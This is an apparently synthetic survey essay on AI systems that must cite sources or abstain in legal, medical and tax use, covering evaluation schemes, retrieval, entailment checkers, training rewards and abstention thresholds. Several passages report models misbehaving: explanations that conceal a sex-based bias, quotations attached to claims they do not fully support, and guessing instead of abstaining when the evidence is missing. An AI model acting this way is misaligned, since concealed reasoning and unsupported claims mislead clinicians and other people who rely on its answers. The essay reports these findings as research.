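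An evaluator would apply these conditions only to consequential claims, those whose truth could change what the user does. The evaluator would then give each claim one of seven labels: direct support, inferential support, partial support, contradiction, no address (the source is on topic but doesn't address the point), out of scope, or unsettled. Evaluators can use "unsettled" when the law is disputed, so they don't have to choose an answer. In the veterans' case, the 30-day rule offers partial support because it covers ordinary civil appeals but not this one.

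The evaluator also judges how the system responded. Taranukhin and Shwartz allow six kinds of response, which a system can combine: answer, narrow the answer, ask for a missing fact, warn, correct a false premise, or abstain. For example, a system could explain how to file an appeal and ask whether a federal agency is involved before it gives a deadline. This is better than having to choose between answering and refusing, because a complete refusal also withholds the parts of an answer that the sources support.

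Their test of the idea is small. They wrote six questions and three answers to each, then labelled 42 pairs of claims and authorities. The test shows that a citation can pass the usual checks and still lack warrant, but not how often this happens in practice, because they wrote the faulty answers themselves.

Warrant makes inference and completeness explicit, but somebody still has to check them. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that each question would take 30 to 60 minutes of expert time, or 125 to 250 hours for a test set of 250 questions. A developer might pay for that once, but few users could spend so long on every answer, and many lack the training. Taranukhin and Shwartz cite a 2022 study in which low-income Americans received inadequate or no legal help for 92% of their civil legal problems. These people have the most to gain from a legal AI tool but are poorly equipped to judge whether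 a rule applies to them.

### Justification instead of "thinking"

Another proposal, from Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, is that AI systems in high-stakes fields should offer a justification instead of a chain of thought. Legal theorists separate the context of discovery, which is how someone arrives at an answer, from the context of justification, which is how they defend it. Lawyers in court usually state a conclusion and defend it, without explaining how the argument occurred to them.

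The format comes from two professional conventions. CREAC, a template for legal writing, stands for conclusion, rule, explanation, analysis and conclusion. BLUF, or "bottom line up front", is a US military standard that many businesses have adopted. The model states its answer first, then presents the relevant facts, defends the answer and restates it.

This is close to deliberate post-rationalisation, since the answer comes before the reasons. Fok and Weld's argument implies that this is not a defect if a reader can check the reasons. The legal template also makes checking easier by separating the rule, which a reader can compare with the source, from the analysis, which contains the inference. But the template has no part that addresses completeness, and a well-organised justification can omit an exception as easily as a chain of thought can.

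Qian and colleagues tested the format on four open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,618 yes-or-no questions from law, medicine and finance. The format reached 83.9% accuracy, compared with 78.6% for chain-of-thought prompts and 80.9% for answers without any explanation. In identifying hearsay evidence, it reached only 54.5%, little better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

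No human reviewers took part in the study, so it doesn't establish that people find the justifications easier to check. Its "faithfulness" scores are misleadingly named because they count technical terms, specific details and phrases such as "based on", and don't measure what caused the answer. An invented statistic could therefore raise the score. Qian and colleagues warn that a structured justification may make a wrong answer more convincing.

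### Bias, audits and new cases

The most serious objection to replacing explanations with sources is that checking answers one at a time can miss a fault that appears only across many of them. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to recommend whether to accept late applications, which the rules allow for "good cause". Every recommendation cites the correct rule. If the system recommends accepting the same excuse more often for men than for women, an official who reviews one file will see nothing wrong. A faithful explanation would show that the applicant's sex affected the recommendation. It would also help the official predict how the system will treat the next applicant.

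Fok and Weld largely concede this. They limit their theory to individual decisions and suggest that explanations may be more useful for debugging models and for regulatory audits.

There is also some evidence that today's self-explanations help with prediction. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions about short case descriptions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five predictor models then guessed how each model would answer a slightly different case, first without the explanation and then with it. If *A* is the predictors' accuracy, the benefit of the explanation is

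(*A*₍with₎ − *A*₍without₎) / (1 − *A*₍without₎),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. An increase from 70% to 79%, for example, is 9 points out of a possible 30, which gives a score of 30%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Self-explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones, so they seem to contain some information that an outsider lacks.

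But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to continue straight and cited a principle against taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. A person reviewing either answer alone would not have seen this pattern, and the explanation concealed it.

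A comparison of two cases exposed it, and an auditor can make such comparisons without asking for an explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates the process. Its system looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one investigation, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in 1 of 30. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2. By contrast, three tools for interpreting a model's internal activations did not help an AI predictor work out which edits would matter.

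This is a good reply for an organisation that controls its own system, but explanations still have some uses. An auditor needs access to the model and some idea of what to change. The model's self-explanation is useful here because it might suggest a cause that nobody had considered, which the auditor can then test. An applicant whom the office has turned down may have no access to the model at all.

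Lack and colleagues argue that another kind of evidence, good clinical studies, can justify the use of an AI tool. Doctors already prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because clinical studies have shown that patients benefit. A study of patient outcomes could also detect harm from missing sources, which a reviewer who reads only the cited passages would not see.

### The FDA's condition for clinical software

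US medical regulation already favours software whose recommendations a clinician can check. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is exempt from the FDA's oversight of medical devices if it meets four criteria. One criterion is that the software is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. Software that fails this test can still be sold, but the FDA treats it as a device. Software that advises patients or caregivers does not qualify for the exemption.

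The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets the criterion. It recommends that software provide more than a link to a source. In one example, a program uses practice guidelines to list treatment options for a patient with end-stage kidney disease. The program identifies the guidelines, so the doctor can check whether they support the options. It also describes how the patient's information matches the guidelines' criteria, which helps the doctor check the inference, and reports whether any expected information was missing from the medical record.

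That last feature covers only part of completeness, because it would not alert the doctor to a newer guideline that the program had missed. The FDA deals with this partly in a footnote, advising developers to keep their information up to date and give users a way to reach current sources. For drug interactions, it suggests a direct link to a trusted source such as DailyMed, a database of drug labels.

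The agency excludes software for urgent decisions because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis. It adds that people in a hurry are more likely to follow automated advice uncritically. The exclusion is consistent with Fok and Weld's theory, since clinicians can't check advice against a source they have no time to read. The National Law Review points out that the exclusion could be broad, because many healthcare settings might count as time-critical. Clinicians who do have enough time may still not open the sources.

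The meaning of "basis" is less clear when the software is a language model. The FDA wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. If a conventional program matches test results to a guideline, its developer can describe this faithfully from the rules the program followed. A language model can write an equally clear description of its logic without having followed it. If "basis" means the guideline and the patient's record, a doctor can review both without trusting the model. But if it means the process that produced the recommendation, she has to rely on the model's explanation of itself.

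## How does such a system produce and check its citations?

Suppose a nurse asks a cite-or-abstain system what blood pressure a 50-year-old man with hypertension and chronic kidney disease should aim for. The answer, below 130/80 mm Hg, is in the American Heart Association's 2025 guideline on high blood pressure. The system has to turn the guideline into searchable text, find the right passage, judge whether that passage is enough, write an answer with a citation and check that answer. It then shows, repairs or withholds the answer.

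Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this case in *Verifiable by Construction*, which tests how well fourteen models support their answers with quotations from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes.

### Preparing the documents

Guidelines and tax forms usually come as PDF files, so a program first extracts the text, divides it into passages and records the document and page of each. The tax-compliance system in *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence*, from March 2026, uses only text from the documents. It converts scanned pages to text with optical character recognition (OCR). It also turns each table row into a sentence that includes the column headings, because a number means little without its heading. Other systems have a language model summarise tables and images, then search the summaries. The paper argues against this because a summary can drop a qualification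 and a reader can't trace it to an exact place in the document.

Errors at this stage are hard to catch later because the automatic checks compare the answer with the stored text, not the original page. If OCR turns 130 into 180, the system can find, quote and verify the wrong figure. The tax system had OCR errors that distorted numbers and cut off footnotes. The guideline test has a similar weakness because GPT-4o transcribed the tables and figures. A "word-for-word" quotation from a table matches the transcription, which may differ from the table. A nurse could notice such a mistake only by opening the original page.

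### Finding the right passage

The simplest search ranks passages by the words they share with the question. A second kind converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and ranks passages by how close their embeddings are to the question's, so "kidney disease" can match "renal impairment". In a third kind, a language model reads a short summary of each section and picks the relevant sections.

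Zhang and colleagues knew which section each question came from, so they could measure how often each search method found it. The top five results included that section for 72.5% of questions with word matching and 79.7% with embeddings. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which chose about four sections from the summaries, found it for 91.9%. The rates of finding an answer are probably a little higher, because another section sometimes contains it too.

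Four guidelines are a small collection to search. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) searched 30.3 million passages from medical papers and reference works for evidence about medical claims. They rated 200 passages from each of four search methods on whether they concerned the right thing, applied to the right patients or condition, came from a trustworthy source, took a clear position on the claim, and were complete. With the best method, only 14.5% of passages met all five criteria. Only 27% of passages matched the claim's scope exactly.

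A search for the nurse's question could return a passage about blood pressure in pregnancy. The system can still recover if it detects that the passage doesn't answer the question.

### Deciding whether the passages are enough

The tax system declines to answer if the similarity score of the best passage is below a threshold. Anyone can inspect this rule, but similarity shows mainly that a passage is on the same subject as the question. For example, a passage on how to measure blood pressure in people with kidney disease could score highly without giving a target blood pressure. The alternative is to have a language model read the passages and judge whether they contain the answer.

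If the system wrongly accepts the passages, the model may fill in what they lack from its parametric knowledge, but a later check of the claim against its source can still catch this. If the system wrongly rejects them, it sends the nurse a refusal that no later step reviews.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

A model can write the blood pressure target and its citation together, or it can draft the whole answer without citations and leave a second pass to find a source for each claim. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* found that of 126 approaches that use external sources, 58% retrieve documents before writing and 18% look for sources after the answer is complete.

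In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing sources while writing an answer with adding citations afterward. They tested four methods of each kind, from plain prompts to systems with several rounds of search, and used the same small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, for all but one. The table gives their main results on four datasets. "Sources included" is the share of the expected sources that appear in the answer. The citation score combines precision (the share of the given citations that are right) with recall (the share of the right citations that the system gives).

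| Dataset | Sources included, citing while writing | Sources included, citing afterwards | Citation score, citing while writing | Citation score, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 99% | 27% | 26% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 27% | 74% | 94% | 75% |

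Two library experts also reviewed 100 outputs for each method and dataset. The sources supported every claim in 78% of answers when the system cited after writing, compared with 69% when it cited while writing. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing after writing for most high-stakes uses, and citing while writing where precision matters most.

The evidence for that recommendation is weaker than it looks. The definition of "sources included" is almost the same as that of recall. A method with 27% recall can't have a combined score above 43%, even if every citation it gives is right, yet the table shows 94% for FEVER. The two measures must count different things, but the difference isn't clear from the stated definitions. Both methods are also too unreliable for a law firm or hospital, because 37% of the answers with citations added afterwards, and 41% of the others, contained a citation that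 was invented or outside the reference set.

Search made a bigger difference than the timing of citations. When Saxena and colleagues gave a search tool to the model that cited while writing, its citation score on FEVER rose from 27% to 77%. The quality of the second pass probably matters too. In an earlier experiment by Gao and colleagues, ChatGPT's citation recall fell sharply when a program attached the best-matching passage to each finished sentence. The strongest method in Saxena and colleagues' study instead searches repeatedly and verifies the citations it attaches.

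Citing afterwards resembles post-rationalisation, because a source found only after the claim was written cannot have influenced it. Such a citation may be correct, but it can't be faithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense. A citation added afterwards can be faithful if the model wrote the draft from retrieved documents and the second pass chooses among those same documents. Some methods use the model's internal signals, such as its attention patterns, to trace which passage a statement came from. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes these methods as closer to interpreters than to built-in attribution.

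Searching for sources after drafting is also risky in practice, because a search for support tends to find it. Suppose the draft gives an outdated blood pressure target of 140/90 and the collection still contains an old guideline with that figure. The second pass can attach the old guideline, and the claim will pass every check against its source. A model that reads both the old and the current guideline before it writes at least has a chance to detect the conflict.

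Citing while writing doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. Zhang and colleagues told their models to write each claim as a full sentence and then add the quotation, so the claim still came before its evidence, as in GopherCite.

### Quotations that software can check

If the system must quote the relevant line of a guideline word for word, a nurse can read it immediately instead of following a link and searching 100 pages for it. A simple program can also check that the quote is real by searching the stored text for the same sequence of characters. The match fails if even one word differs, and unlike a language model, the program gives the same result every time.

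Zhang and colleagues relaxed the rule slightly. Their program ignored differences in capitalization, spacing and the style of dashes and quotation marks. It also accepted a quotation with an ellipsis if the remaining fragments appeared in the right order. A model could use an ellipsis to omit an exception, but the models rarely used ellipses.

GPT-4o-mini wrote 222 questions, three for each of 74 subsections of the guidelines: one factual, one about a specific patient and one about how to discuss the matter with a patient. All fourteen models received the same retrieved sections and had to answer in two or three sentences, with a quotation after each claim. The program checked the quotations, and DeepSeek V4 Flash then judged whether they supported everything in the sentence. The percentages in the last two columns are shares of all sentences that made a clinical claim, so a sentence with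 several claims counts once.

| Model | Quotations that matched the source | Sentences with a matching quotation | Sentences fully supported by their quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.2% | 97.6% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.1% | 97.9% | 33.1% |
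| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 56.5% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.2% | 36.3% | 13.2% |

Eleven of the fourteen models attached a genuine quotation to more than 90% of their sentences, so invented quotations are close to a solved problem for all but the smaller models. The bigger remaining problem is that an exact quotation can fail to support the claim beside it. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended 81 mg of aspirin a day, from the twelfth week of pregnancy, to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation gives the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the twelfth week. In most such cases, the model added a detail, as it did here. In others, it made a recommendation sound stronger than it was or applied it to too many patients. The quotations almost never contradicted the claims.

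Claude Opus 5 scored low partly because the instructions called for a short quotation. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a quotation that supports every point, its score rose from 37.1% to 54.0%, and GPT-5 mini's rose to 88.6%. The 37.1% was also the lowest of three runs, and the other two gave about 43%. They also had DeepSeek V4 Flash search the sections each model had read for the missing evidence. Including the sentences for which it found some, 85.1% of Claude Opus 5's sentences had full support. So the model had usually quoted too little rather than invented the extra detail. But someone who sees only the quotation can't tell whether the model made up a detail or left the evidence for it out of the quotation.

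For the patient with kidney disease, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the right target with a citation. It then added, without a citation, that this was a Class I recommendation (the strongest grade) with strong evidence for the systolic figure. A check that every claim has a citation would flag the second sentence.

### Entailment checks and their errors

Matching characters doesn't test meaning, so many systems add an entailment check, which tests whether the cited passage supports each claim. Early systems used small models trained only for this task, while newer ones often prompt a general language model. The checker can miss an unsupported claim or flag a supported one. Its recall is the share of unsupported claims that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

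The task is easiest when the right passage is short and already at hand. *Verifiable by Construction* reports that two of its researchers reviewed 70 of DeepSeek V4 Flash's verdicts. Both agreed with all 30 verdicts of full support. Of the 30 claims it had rated as partly supported, one reviewer judged 4 to be fully supported and the other judged 5, so the checker was a little too strict. Because only 30 verdicts of full support were reviewed, though, the true rate of wrongly approved claims could still be as high as about 10%.

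Checkers also disagree about how much support is enough. DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 73.5% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's quoted sentences as fully supported, while Grok 4.3 rated 53.6% of the same sentences that way. The percentage of supported claims that a developer reports therefore depends partly on which checker it used.

#### Legal citations

Checking becomes much harder when the checker has to find the source itself. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, built a benchmark of 1,300 short legal texts. They took 1,000 excerpts from US appeal briefs filed before 2022, when AI-written errors were unlikely, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 texts are statements by language models of what a court decided, most of them wrong. There are five kinds of error:

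- The cited case does not exist.
- The case name and the reference belong to different cases.
- The page number is wrong.
- The quotation differs from the original by a word or two.
- The text misdescribes what the court decided.

GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors without a legal database or web search, and 84.4% with them. With these tools, only 40.8% of its flags were right, so a lawyer using it would have to investigate about three false alarms for every two real errors. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, found fewer of the errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were right. Liu and colleagues planted far more errors than a normal brief contains, so false alarms would probably make up an even larger share of flags in practice.

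Many false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database that the checkers used. The test included 132 correct citations that are missing from it. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as errors, while GPT-5, which searched other sources more often, flagged 25.0%. Each checker was also limited to 30 steps per excerpt, and GPT-5 ran out on 29.5% of the excerpts, although half of all excerpts contain no more than two citations. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations.

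A cite-or-abstain system avoids much of this work because it cites only documents it holds. The software can fill in the document name and page number and compare quotations character by character. GPT-5 missed 4.8% of the altered quotations, which a character match would have caught if the full text had been available. But a character match can't check whether a document is described correctly. GPT-5 missed 16.8% of the misdescribed decisions, the errors most likely to change the outcome of a case.

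#### Medical claims

The results are worse for free-form medical answers. Huang and colleagues tested their system on answers about mental health and pregnancy in which clinicians had marked the factual errors. The system split each answer into claims and retrieved ten passages for each claim. A checker then labelled each claim supported, refuted, lacking evidence or ambiguous.

Of the 225 sentences examined most closely, 86 contained an error. With the best search method, GPT-5.4 judged a claim false in only 22 of those 86 (25.6%). It also judged claims false in 17 of the 139 correct sentences.

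A cite-or-abstain system would be stricter, since it should reject claims that lack evidence as well as claims that the evidence refutes. If every label except "supported" counts as a rejection, GPT-5.4 caught 48 of the 86 errors (55.8%) but also rejected 54 of the 139 correct sentences. A system using this rule would have withheld more correct sentences than incorrect ones.

Most of the obvious remedies did not help. GPT-5.4 used about eight times as many reasoning tokens (units of text) at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its recall stayed at 25.6%. Searching Google instead of the fixed collection lowered recall to 17.4%. Mistral Small 3, a much weaker model, had the highest recall at 34.9%, but seemingly through faulty reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 graded the checkers' written reasoning at six steps, such as selecting passages, interpreting them and drawing a conclusion. It found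 no fault at any step in 89% of GPT-5.4's explanations and 64% of Mistral's.

This suggests that GPT-5.4 often read its passages properly and still missed the error because the passages did not reveal it. The grades are uncertain, since human annotators agreed with 80% of Claude's labels, and the grades assess written explanations, which may not reflect the model's actual reasoning. But the clinicians' notes also support this interpretation. One answer equated dizziness on standing with orthostatic hypotension. A clinician marked this wrong because orthostatic hypotension is a specific diagnosis, and a person can feel dizzy without having it. A passage that uses the terms loosely would appear to support the claim.

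Huang and colleagues' evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw, which is that checking claims against retrieved passages has a fundamental limit in open-ended medicine. The clinicians judged whether each sentence was true, but an entailment check can establish only whether the passages support it. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims for which the collection held about 90% of the source papers, GPT-5.4 refuted 81.4% of the false claims, but its precision was only 57.3%. Entailment checks are therefore much more useful for questions about a known set of guidelines than for any medical question a patient might ask.

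### Showing, repairing or withholding the answer

If every claim passes, the system shows the answer with its citations. If one fails, as in the aspirin recommendation, the system could look for a longer quotation that includes the twelfth week, delete that detail, rewrite the answer or withhold it.

A longer quotation can often supply the missing evidence. In the guideline test, a search found such evidence for 316 of the 345 Claude Opus 5 sentences with an unsupported addition, and the program confirmed that each new quotation was genuine. Adding these quotations makes the answer easier to check, but it attaches evidence to a claim that has already been written.

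Deleting an unsupported detail can be dangerous if the detail is a limit or an exception. If the system removes the twelfth week from the aspirin recommendation, the quotation fully supports what remains, but a nurse reading it no longer learns when to start.

Each rewrite gives a faulty answer another chance to pass the checker. Suppose a checker misses 17% of faulty answers, about GPT-5's rate for misdescribed court decisions, and the model writes three faulty answers in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Limiting the number of attempts reduces this risk, as long as the system abstains once it reaches the limit.

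### A complete system for tax questions

The tax-compliance system combines most of these steps in a simple form. It covers 298 public documents from the US Internal Revenue Service and the tax authorities of California and New York, divided into 10,491 passages. When an analyst asks a question, the system ranks the passages by their embeddings and abstains if the best score is too low. Otherwise it gives the top passages to Llama 3.2 3B, a very small open model, and instructs it to answer using only those passages.

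Every paragraph of the answer must cite a document, page range and passage. A program checks that the citation is present and in the right format. If it isn't, the model tries again with firmer instructions, and after several failures the system abstains. No automatic step checks whether the cited passage supports the paragraph, which may contain several claims, so the analyst has to check this.

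The evaluation used 55 handwritten questions. Human review found that the cited text fully supported the claims in 94.5% of cases and that 1.8% of claims had no evidence. The system abstained correctly in 88.0% of cases, and its average usefulness score was 4.2 out of 5. All the answers had correctly formatted citations, which was guaranteed because the system withholds any answer that fails the format check.

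These are good results for such a small model, but they are weak evidence. The percentages for support and unsupported claims equal 52 and 1 out of 55, but the system declined some of the 55 questions. A refusal has no citation to assess, so it is unclear what the reviewers counted. The protocol describes one person reviewing each answer, so there is no measure of agreement between reviewers. The paper compares its design with ordinary RAG only in words. It reports no test of the same model with the citation rule or the threshold switched off, so it is unknown how much either contributed. The questions also excluded calculations and personal circumstances, which are common in real tax work.

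### Training a model to cite or decline

The tax system imposes its rules from outside the model, but developers can also train the model to follow them. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it produces more of the outputs that earn a high reward. They wanted to avoid two failures of earlier training methods. Rewarding only right answers teaches a model to guess when the evidence is missing, and concentrating on refusals can make it decline questions it could have answered.

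Zhao and colleagues began with questions for which people had already marked the supporting passages. They used several search methods to retrieve passages for each question, then made sure the supporting passage was present in half the examples and replaced it with a distracting one in the other half. The remaining passages were often still on the right topic, so the model couldn't learn to decline simply by spotting an irrelevant subject.

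The model then had to choose between two formats. It could quote its evidence and answer, or it could state that the evidence was insufficient. The reward depended on the format, the choice and the content, in that order:

- An answer in neither format earned 0.
- The right format with the wrong choice earned 0.5.
- A correct statement that the evidence was insufficient earned 1.5.
- A correct choice to answer earned 1.5 + *C*, where *C* measures how closely the quoted evidence and the answer matched the reference versions.

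If the evidence was missing, a right answer from memory with an irrelevant quotation earned only 0.5. This makes the reward stricter than one based on accuracy alone. But it still leans towards answering. If *p* is the probability that the evidence is sufficient, answering has the higher expected reward whenever

*p* > 1 / (2 + *C*).

For *C* = 1, that means any probability above one third. A hospital that considers a wrong answer worse than a refusal would want a higher threshold.

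Zhao and colleagues tested the method on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage. The table compares Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, before and after training.

| Qwen3-4B | Right answers when evidence was present | Recognised missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| QASPER, before | 78.8% | 42.2% |
| QASPER, after | 74.3% | 74.9% |
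| HotpotQA, before | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| HotpotQA, after | 91.6% | 66.2% |

On QASPER, the model became much better at recognising missing evidence and slightly worse at answering. The gains on HotpotQA were small. Two older training methods favoured one goal at the expense of the other. On HotpotQA, a version of Qwen3-4B trained with TrustAlign recognised 96.6% of the cases with missing evidence but answered only 11.5% of the other questions correctly. An eight-billion-parameter model trained with ARENA answered 87.8% correctly but never recognised that evidence was missing.

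The new method is not strictly cite-or-abstain, because when the evidence is insufficient, the model may still answer from its parametric knowledge if it adds a warning, which a busy reader could overlook. The training also requires people to mark the evidence for every question. Zhao and colleagues tested only two small models, without repeated runs. When the evidence for a HotpotQA question was missing, the trained Qwen3-4B still failed to indicate this about a third of the time.

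## How does it decide when to abstain, and what does abstaining cost?

A system that can decline has to weigh the harm of a wrong answer against the loss of a right one. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs *c* points and declining earns nothing. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

Answering beats declining only if this is above zero, which means

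*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

When a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, *c* is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If a hospital considers a wrong dose nine times as harmful as a right one is useful, *c* is 9 and the system should answer only if *p* exceeds 0.9. The threshold of one third in Zhao and colleagues' training reward corresponds to *c* = 0.5, which treats a wrong answer as only half as harmful as a right one is useful.

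Refusals also burden the pharmacist, who still needs the dose and now has to find it herself. If the system loses *d* points for each refusal, the threshold falls to (*c* − *d*) / (1 + *c*). With *c* = 9 and *d* = 0.5, the system should answer whenever *p* exceeds 0.85.

The rule works only as well as the estimate of *p*. If a system puts *p* at 0.95 when its answers are right 80% of the time, it will answer above the threshold of 0.9 and lose an average of one point per question. In a cite-or-abstain system, *p* also has to be the probability that the answer is both right and supported by the documents, since a correct answer from memory violates the citation requirement.

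### Coverage and selective risk

Two measures describe how a system performs at a given threshold: coverage, the share of questions it answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, and the documents contain no answer to 200 of them. Without a gate (a step that can block an answer), the system answers all 1,000. All 200 answers to the unanswerable questions count as wrong, and so do 5% of the other 800. A developer then adds a gate that blocks answers to 90% of the unanswerable questions but also to 15% of the answerable ones.

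| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions answered | 200 | 20 |
| Answerable questions answered | 800 | 680 |
| Right answers | 760 | 646 |
| Wrong answers | 240 | 54 |
| Coverage | 100% | 70% |
| Selective risk | 24% | 7.7% |

Of the gate's 300 refusals, 186 prevent wrong answers and 114 (38%) withhold right ones. If refusals score zero, the gate raises the total score whenever *c*, the penalty for a wrong answer, is above 114/186, or about 0.61. At *c* = 9, it raises the score from −1,400 to 160.

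The result also depends heavily on the share of questions the documents can answer. If they could answer only half, the same gate would leave a selective risk of 15%. A vendor's error rate is therefore of little use to a hospital unless the share of unanswerable questions in the vendor's test was about the same as in the questions the hospital's staff ask.

### Guessing without documents

Some models abstain far more readily than others. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests whether models can answer 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law and health, and whether they abstain when they can't. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

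In November 2026, Artificial Analysis put this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The effort setting also seems to matter, since Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort in the current results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

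A model can have a low rate and still answer few questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. The model with the highest overall score, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly but appears to guess on more than half of the others. The test subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which sets *c* at 1. Claude Fable 5.2's overall score is 67, so it must answer about 12% of the questions incorrectly. At *c* = 9, the same answers would score about −29, worse than declining every question, although a model might guess less if its instructions set that penalty.

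These figures concern parametric knowledge. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), says the test covers knowledge embedded in the model, and the questions come without documents. A cite-or-abstain system should refuse all such questions, however well the model knows the answers. The rates suggest which models might answer from memory when the retrieved text falls short, but a model could behave quite differently when given documents.

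### Why searching can weaken abstention

In practice, giving a model documents can encourage it to answer even when they don't contain the answer, although it can see whether they do.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient context for a question if it allows at least one plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the context becomes sufficient. A system can judge sufficiency before it writes anything, whereas an entailment check needs a finished answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched human judgements of sufficiency in 93% of 115 difficult cases.

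Joren and colleagues then compared how often models declined to answer with and without retrieved text. With retrieval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals fell from 84.1% of questions to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, since a model should answer when the retrieved text contains the answer. But when the text was insufficient, all the models still often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. These models are two years old, so this finding matters more than the exact percentages.

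Joren and colleagues considered it too blunt to decline whenever the context is insufficient, because the larger models were right in 35% to 62% of such cases. Sometimes the model produced the whole answer from memory, sometimes it filled in one missing fact that way, and sometimes it guessed a yes-or-no question correctly. Under that rule, a general-purpose assistant would lose all these correct answers. A cite-or-abstain system has to give them up anyway because no document supports them, and better engineering cannot remove this loss.

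The paper's method combines the sufficiency judgement with the model's stated confidence to predict whether an answer will be wrong, and abstains when the predicted risk is above a chosen level. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on one dataset, this raised accuracy by more than 5 percentage points over using confidence alone, with the same share of questions answered. For a smaller model on another dataset, the sufficiency judgement added nothing. Because the method predicts whether an answer is correct rather than whether a source supports it, it could approve an answer that has no source. It also relies partly on the model's report about itself, the kind of evidence that citations were meant to replace.

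*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models that decide when to search. Half of the study's 1,188 questions have no proper answer. Some are about something unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") and some leave out an essential detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state).

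With search, the average accuracy of nine models on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while the share of unanswerable questions they declined fell from 53.6% to 47.7%. (Xie and colleagues report the rate without search as 54.7%, but their results for the individual models average 53.6%.) Almost two thirds of the fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them improved slightly. That change is small given that the test's automatic judge agreed with people 84% of the time, so the evidence that search makes most models worse at abstaining is weak. The results show much more clearly that search doesn't make them good at it, since they still answered about half of the questions they should have declined.

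How often models declined to answer depended heavily on what the search returned. Xie and colleagues had a model sort the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions by whether they supported an answer or indicated that there was none. Six models declined only 16% to 20% of the time when all the documents supported an answer, but 89% to 99% of the time when all of them indicated that there was none. Only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents indicated that there was no answer, because people mostly write down what they know. For example, the label for New Day has no statement that information about BNP is missing, so a model has to infer this from the absence of any mention.

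GPT-4o-mini also became less likely to decline an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones in the same conversation. A nurse who has received eight good answers in a row might therefore be more likely to get an unsupported ninth, by which point she has come to trust the system.

### Instructions and enforced gates

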